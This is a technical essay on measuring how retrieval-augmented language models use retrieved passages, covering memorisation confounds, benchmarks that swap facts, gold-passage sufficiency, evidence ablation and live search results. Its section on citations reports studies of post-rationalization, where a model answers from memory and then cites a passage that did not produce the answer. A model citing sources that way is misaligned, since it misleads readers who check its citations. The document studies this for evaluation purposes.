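A model that remembers the answer usually loses less accuracy when the tester adds distractors. So a large fall in accuracy is still good evidence of distraction, but a small one can come from either careful reading or memory.

The simplest remedy is to ask every question without passages and drop the ones the model gets right, as MIRAGE does with a Llama model. To compare several models fairly, the tester has to drop every question that any of them answers correctly without passages, which may leave a small set of mostly obscure questions. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *PRGB Benchmark* that newer models train on more text and eventually memorise even little-known facts.

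The filter also misses knowledge that becomes useful only alongside a passage. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang et al., 2024) gives the example of a question about the role that an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played on the television series *Married... with Children*. The retrieved text lists the film's actresses but not their television roles. A model that doesn't know the film's cast would fail without passages, so the filter would keep the question. With the passage, the model could read the actress's name and remember her role.

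A tester can instead keep all the questions and report results separately for known and unknown ones. *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* does this for several models. The table shows results for Gemma3-27B on trivia questions with one passage in the prompt. "Known" questions are those the model answered correctly with no passage.

| Passage | Known: right | Known: abstained | Unknown: right | Unknown: abstained |
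|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 90.4% | 3.1% | 65.2% | 7.0% |
| Distractor | 8.5% | 61.8% | 0.7% | 74.2% |
| Random | 1.7% | 97.6% | 0% | 98.1% |

With a relevant passage, the model scored 25 points higher on the known questions. Memory may have supplied the difference, or the known questions may just be easier. In the random row, the model declined almost every question that it could answer unaided. This shows only that it withholds an answer when the passage is off the subject, not that it grounds its answers in relevant passages. Given a relevant passage, it could still answer from memory and use the passage only as a cue to answer.

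The researchers also compared the model's internal state at the end of the prompt with its state after the question alone. Relevant passages changed the state little and random ones changed it a lot, which they take as a sign that relevant passages mostly confirm what the model knows. That interpretation seems too strong. The change was also small for questions the model could not answer without passages, yet relevant passages raised accuracy on those questions from zero to 65.2%. A small change in the internal state can therefore accompany a large gain in information.

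### Replacing the facts

Tan and colleagues' Placeholder-RAG-Benchmark keeps models from answering from memory by changing the answers. It starts from facts in the form of an entity, a relation and a value, such as a piece of music, its performance and a date. The researchers replace the value with a placeholder, and a language model writes a document that contains the placeholder and other true facts about the entity. The same process produces the distractor documents, so their style matches. At test time a program fills the placeholder with a value of the right type, so the model being tested never sees a blank. Each question runs with three different values, and its score is the average.

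For a question about when Mozart performed the Turkish March, the gold document gives November 9, 1786, while a distractor gives October 7, 1783 as the date that Bobby McFerrin, a living singer, performed it. GPT-4o answered October 7, 1783. No model could have memorised that date, so the error must have come from the distractor.

The benchmark has 3,887 English and 3,387 Chinese questions. Its distractors are about an unrelated entity, a "sibling" entity of the same kind, or the broader entity the subject belongs to. Tan and colleagues kept the number of distractors at five but replaced four unrelated ones with three about siblings and one about the broader entity.

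| Model | English, unrelated | English, mostly similar | Chinese, unrelated | Chinese, mostly similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.0% | 84.7% | 95.3% | 80.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 89.1% | 87.4% | 95.6% | 92.9% |

The larger model lost less in both languages. That advantage probably reflects better reading here, though in ordinary tests it could come from knowing more answers. This is a good answer to the objection that controlled tests only measure memory.

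Changing the value also exposes lucky answers. The Qwen2.5 models got some of the three versions right and others wrong for about 30% of the questions, so the result of a single run on those questions would have been arbitrary.

Swapping values in documents requires a lot of checking. Several strong models failed about 30% of the samples even with no noise and the underlying facts supplied, and people had to review and correct those samples for problems such as a new value contradicting something else in the document. The altered documents are also false, so a model that correctly rejects a wrong date for a famous event loses marks. Invented events avoid that conflict. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) uses NeoQA in its experiments, a set of questions about fabricated news, so there is no true answer to remember. However, its corpus doesn't describe any real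 subject that a deployed system would search.

### When the gold passage is not enough

A benchmark may label a passage as gold even though the passage doesn't contain enough information to answer the question. Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if some plausible answer to the question follows from the information in it. For the question "What country does Ali live in?", the sentence "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because Paris could be the city in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient. Judging sufficiency doesn't require a reference answer, and a context can be sufficient even if its information is false.

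To label contexts automatically, the researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the definition and one worked example. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 question-context pairs. Many benchmarks find gold passages by checking whether the context contains the reference answer as a string, and that method matched the human labels on 81%.

They then applied Gemini to three question sets. It judged the context insufficient for 55.4% of the MuSiQue questions, which is surprisingly high because each question comes with passages that are supposed to contain all the evidence. The researchers cut contexts at 6,000 tokens, but allowing 10,000 made almost no difference. Some of the 55.4% may be labelling error, because the 115 test pairs came from other question sets and MuSiQue's multi-step questions are harder to judge.

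When the context was insufficient, leading models answered 35% to 62% of the questions correctly. Joren and colleagues attribute most of this to knowledge from training. They also list yes-or-no questions, choices between two options, lucky guesses about what ambiguous questions meant, and mistakes by the model that labelled the contexts or judged the answers. In a distractor test, correct answers that arose in any of these ways would count as resistance to noise.

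Retrieval also made models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it. Chen, Hua and Xiao found a similar weakness in 12 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They told the models to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer, but the models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence. Phi-4, which answered the fewest of these, also refused 18.3% of the questions with sufficient evidence.

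Automatic checks of the gold passages are useful but unreliable on hard cases. Chen, Hua and Xiao built pairs of similar inputs in which only one had enough evidence, and measured how often a method scored the sufficient one higher. Guessing would give 0.5. A frontier model asked about sufficiency averaged 0.784, and their own scorer, which combines three small models, averaged 0.837. The verdict can also change between runs. In an example from *Knowing What's Missing* (2025), a model judged the same text about Metallica's 2004 earnings twice. One answer was that the text did not separate out the tour income, and the other was that the text stated the tour had earned $43.1 million.

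The gold-only condition partly protects the measured loss from gold passages that lack the answer. If the model doesn't know the answer either, it normally fails with and without distractors, so the question adds nothing to the loss. Questions that the model answers by guessing or from memory can still affect the loss. Testers can run the automatic check several times on each gold passage and have a person read those with mixed results.

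### Citations to passages the model did not use

Many RAG systems cite a passage for each statement, but the statement may not have come from that passage. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also causally affected the statement. This definition is stricter than the one behind faithfulness scores, which can give full credit for repeating a distractor. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany could write "Berlin" from its training data, then look for a document that agrees and cite it. The citation would be correct but unfaithful, and a reader who checked it would find nothing wrong. The researchers call this post-rationalization.

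They tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model trained for RAG, on Natural Questions. After the model had answered with citations, they copied a cited phrase, typically two to four tokens long, onto the end of a different document and asked again. The new answer repeated the phrase in 63% to 70% of cases. In those cases, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time when it was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the first answer had cited it for something else.

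Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B. They planted four words from the model's answer in a relevant passage that it had not cited, and added a control that the original test lacked, the same prompt without the planted words. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead.

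| Question set | Claims whose citation moved to the planted passage |
|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 52 of 371 (14.0%) |
| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 (9.1%) |
| HAGRID | 64 of 433 (14.8%) |
| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 (2.9%) |

The first three sets draw on Wikipedia and together give a rate of 13%, far below 57%. In this version of the test, removing the planted words restores the original prompt, so the control rate is zero by design and does not explain the gap. Wallat and colleagues also left out answers that did not repeat the phrase, but counting all of those as unmoved would lower 57% only to between 36% and 40%. The rest of the gap probably comes from the different model and citation format.

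The control matters more for documents that the answer already cites elsewhere. If the tester counts any citation of the altered document, Qwen2.5-7B cites it in 79% to 90% of cases. This high rate doesn't show that the planted words caused the citations, because the rate without them is 100%, as the researchers picked documents that had already been cited. Counting only citations attached to the claim in question gives an effect of 11 to 20 points.

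Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that, in their flagged cases, a model told to answer from the passages may be right to cite the cartoon summary, because the summary partly supports the claim once it contains the words. The test shows that a citation can depend on matching words, but not that the answer came from memory.

The same study compared Qwen2.5-7B with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by rewarding correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than Qwen2.5-7B, and one was three points worse on RAGTruth. The study could not reliably detect differences smaller than about seven points, and it supplied fixed passages instead of letting the agents search. The result is still a reason not to treat rising accuracy as evidence of better grounding.

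### Deleting or altering the gold passage

Removing the evidence tests a model's dependence on it more directly. *EviScope* (Deswal, 2026) asks each of 40 SQuAD questions with the supporting passage, with that passage plus unrelated ones, with the support removed, and with a contradictory passage added. The model should answer in the first two cases, abstain in the third and report a conflict in the fourth. The paper tests three models, each with a plain prompt and with one that tells the model to classify the evidence before responding. In the table, "noise robustness" is the share of questions for which a model gave the right answer and source both with and without the unrelated passages.

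| Model | Prompt | Noise robustness | Abstained without support | Reported the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain | 67.5% | 100% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Classify first | 67.5% | 20.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Plain | 57.5% | 100% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Classify first | 77.5% | 90.0% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Plain | 90.0% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Classify first | 90.0% | 100% | 95.0% |

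Qwen was equally robust to noise with both prompts but responded very differently once the supporting evidence was removed. When it failed to abstain, it usually reported a conflict where none existed rather than answering from memory, so counting every such failure as reliance on memory would be wrong. Llama was more robust to noise than Qwen, but it was also more likely to answer without support, and it ignored most of the contradictions.

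Deleting a passage shows whether the model gives the answer only when the evidence is present, and altering the passage shows whether the answer changes to match. Using both tests distinguishes cases that would look the same under either one alone. In the table, the tester first deletes the *Honeysuckle Rose* passage, then restores it with the title changed to *Smokey and the Bandit II*.

| Passage deleted | Passage altered | Likely explanation |
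|---|---|---|
| Abstains | "Smokey and the Bandit II" | The answer comes from the passage |
| Abstains | "Honeysuckle Rose" | The passage prompts an answer from memory |
| "Honeysuckle Rose" | "Smokey and the Bandit II" | The model knows the answer but follows the passage |
| "Honeysuckle Rose" | "Honeysuckle Rose" | The passage has little or no effect |

In the third case, deletion alone would suggest that the original answer was ungrounded, although the model may well have taken it from the passage and used memory only as a fallback. Wallat and colleagues' definition allows for this. It requires a faithful model to change either its statement or how it reaches that statement, for example by using another document, when someone alters the relevant information. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't prove that a citation is unfaithful. A model may also reject the altered passage as false.

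Removing the evidence works only if no other passage supports the answer. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) trains models to check claims using examples with the evidence removed. Without the step that completes the evidence labels, supporting text remained in examples that were meant to have none, and the model's F1 for selecting evidence on climate claims fell from 66.7 to 41.3. In a distractor test, false negatives (passages labeled as distractors that actually support the answer) would cause the same problem.

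The tester also has to replace the removed passage without making the change obvious. Chen, Hua and Xiao replaced a needed HotpotQA passage with a distractor and found that they could identify the complete set in 94.1% of pairs using simple word overlap between the question and passages. Adding the same 20 passages to both sets cut this to 51.0%, close to chance. A removal test is therefore more convincing when the prompt already contains distractors, which is a good reason to run the two tests together.

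### Grounded answers that are false

An answer can depend entirely on the gold passage and still be wrong, because the passage may be mistaken or out of date. Joren and colleagues found that for some answers marked wrong despite sufficient context, the source differed from the reference answer. The placeholder benchmark deliberately separates grounding from truth, so a model must repeat invented dates to get a perfect score.

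Benchmarks usually use gold passages that agree with the reference answer, so their scores don't measure errors in the documents. Suppose a system answers from the gold passage 95% of the time in a test, and 90% of the passages in its real collection are correct and current. If the two are independent, the share of answers that are both grounded and true is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. Reducing distraction further could not raise that share above 90%.

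The argument for scoring grounding alone is that it assigns the error to the right component. If an answer matches an outdated passage, the collection needs updating, and training the model to rely less on its passages would make good documents less useful. This argument is weaker when the prompt contains signs that a passage is unreliable, such as an old date. Deswal notes that EviScope requires a conflict report every time, although a real system could resolve some conflicts from the sources' dates or authority. Testers can score each answer against both the passage and a current reference, and report both scores.

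### Injected distractors and live search results

Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared synthetic passages with ones returned by a search system. Their dataset, DRUID, starts from 1,329 claims assessed by professional fact-checkers. For each claim, the researchers took a summary from the fact-checking site and added the best passages from Google and Bing results, ranked by a commercial reranker. Annotators labelled 5,490 claim-passage pairs for relevance and for whether the passage supported or refuted the claim. Half of the automatically retrieved passages took no clear position on the claim or contained too little to settle it.

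The two synthetic datasets used for comparison contain no such passages. CounterFact fills templates with altered facts, and ConflictQA relies on model-written text. Both contradict the model's memory more often than real search results do. Llama 3.1 8B's prior answers conflicted with 97.4% of CounterFact's supporting passages, 71.2% of ConflictQA's refuting ones and 58.1% of DRUID's supporting ones. Most of DRUID's supporting passages therefore conflicted with the model's memory, although the researchers call such conflicts rare in retrieved data.

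To measure how far a passage moves a model, they ask whether a claim is true, false or undecided, and record the probability of each reply with and without the passage. For reply t, claim C and evidence E, the change is

$$\Delta P(t) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{P(t \mid C,E) - P(t \mid C)}{1 - P(t \mid C)} & \text{if the probability does not fall} \\[2ex] \dfrac{P(t \mid C,E) - P(t \mid C)}{P(t \mid C)} & \text{if it falls} \end{cases}$$

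The accumulated context usage score is

$$\text{ACU} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_t D(t)\,\Delta P(t)$$

D(t) is 1 for the reply that the evidence supports and −1 for the other two, so the score runs from −1 to 1. Suppose a passage refutes the claim that "On the Road Again" comes from *Smokey and the Bandit II*. If the probability of "false" rises from 0.3 to 0.6, that of "true" falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and that of "undecided" stays at 0.1, the changes are 0.43, −0.50 and 0, and ACU is (0.43 + 0.50 + 0)/3 = 0.31.

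On the synthetic sets, models moved strongly towards supporting passages and often away from refuting ones, while on DRUID they moved less towards supporting passages and rarely away from refuting ones. No single property of a passage, such as its length or its similarity to the claim, predicted the effect well. Hagström and colleagues tested two models on fact-checking with one passage at a time, so the results apply more to artificial conflicts than to distractors beside a gold passage. They are a good reason not to estimate real-world behaviour from model-written contradictions.

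*ARMOR* gives counts for an embedding retriever's top three results on multi-step questions. "Inconsequential" passages are related to the question but not essential to it.

| Question set | Gold | Inconsequential | Irrelevant | Average gold passages in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 21.9% | 30.0% | 48.1% | 0.66 |
| MuSiQue | 12.9% | 35.7% | 51.4% | 0.39 |
| HotpotQA | 17.1% | 33.9% | 49.0% | 0.51 |

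These questions typically need at least two gold passages, but the retriever returned fewer than one on average. A mixed condition that always includes all the evidence is therefore much easier in that respect than this retriever's output. It may be harder in another, because about half of the retrieved passages were unrelated to the question and few injected sets contain so many. The study's own controlled test also differs from real search results, because it varies the share of gold documents among five by using model-written paraphrases of the same document, which a retriever would seldom return together.

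Controlled tests are still necessary because search results vary in many ways at once, and a tester using a live retriever cannot hold the gold passage, its position and the prompt length fixed. Hagström and colleagues say that they cannot draw any conclusions about causes from their correlations.

The two kinds of test can be combined. The tester labels a sample of live prompts by type, measures accuracy on each type in a controlled test, and weights the results by how often each type occurs:

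$$\text{expected accuracy} = \sum_j w_j\, s_j$$

Here w_j is the share of live prompts of type j and s_j is the accuracy on that type. Suppose 20% of live prompts contain the gold passage with hard distractors, 40% contain it with weak ones and 40% lack it, and that accuracy on the three types is 70%, 78% and 20%. Expected accuracy is 0.14 + 0.31 + 0.08, or about 53%. Raising accuracy with hard distractors to 78% would add less than two points. Retrieving the gold passage, along with weak distractors, for half of the prompts that lack it would add almost 12.
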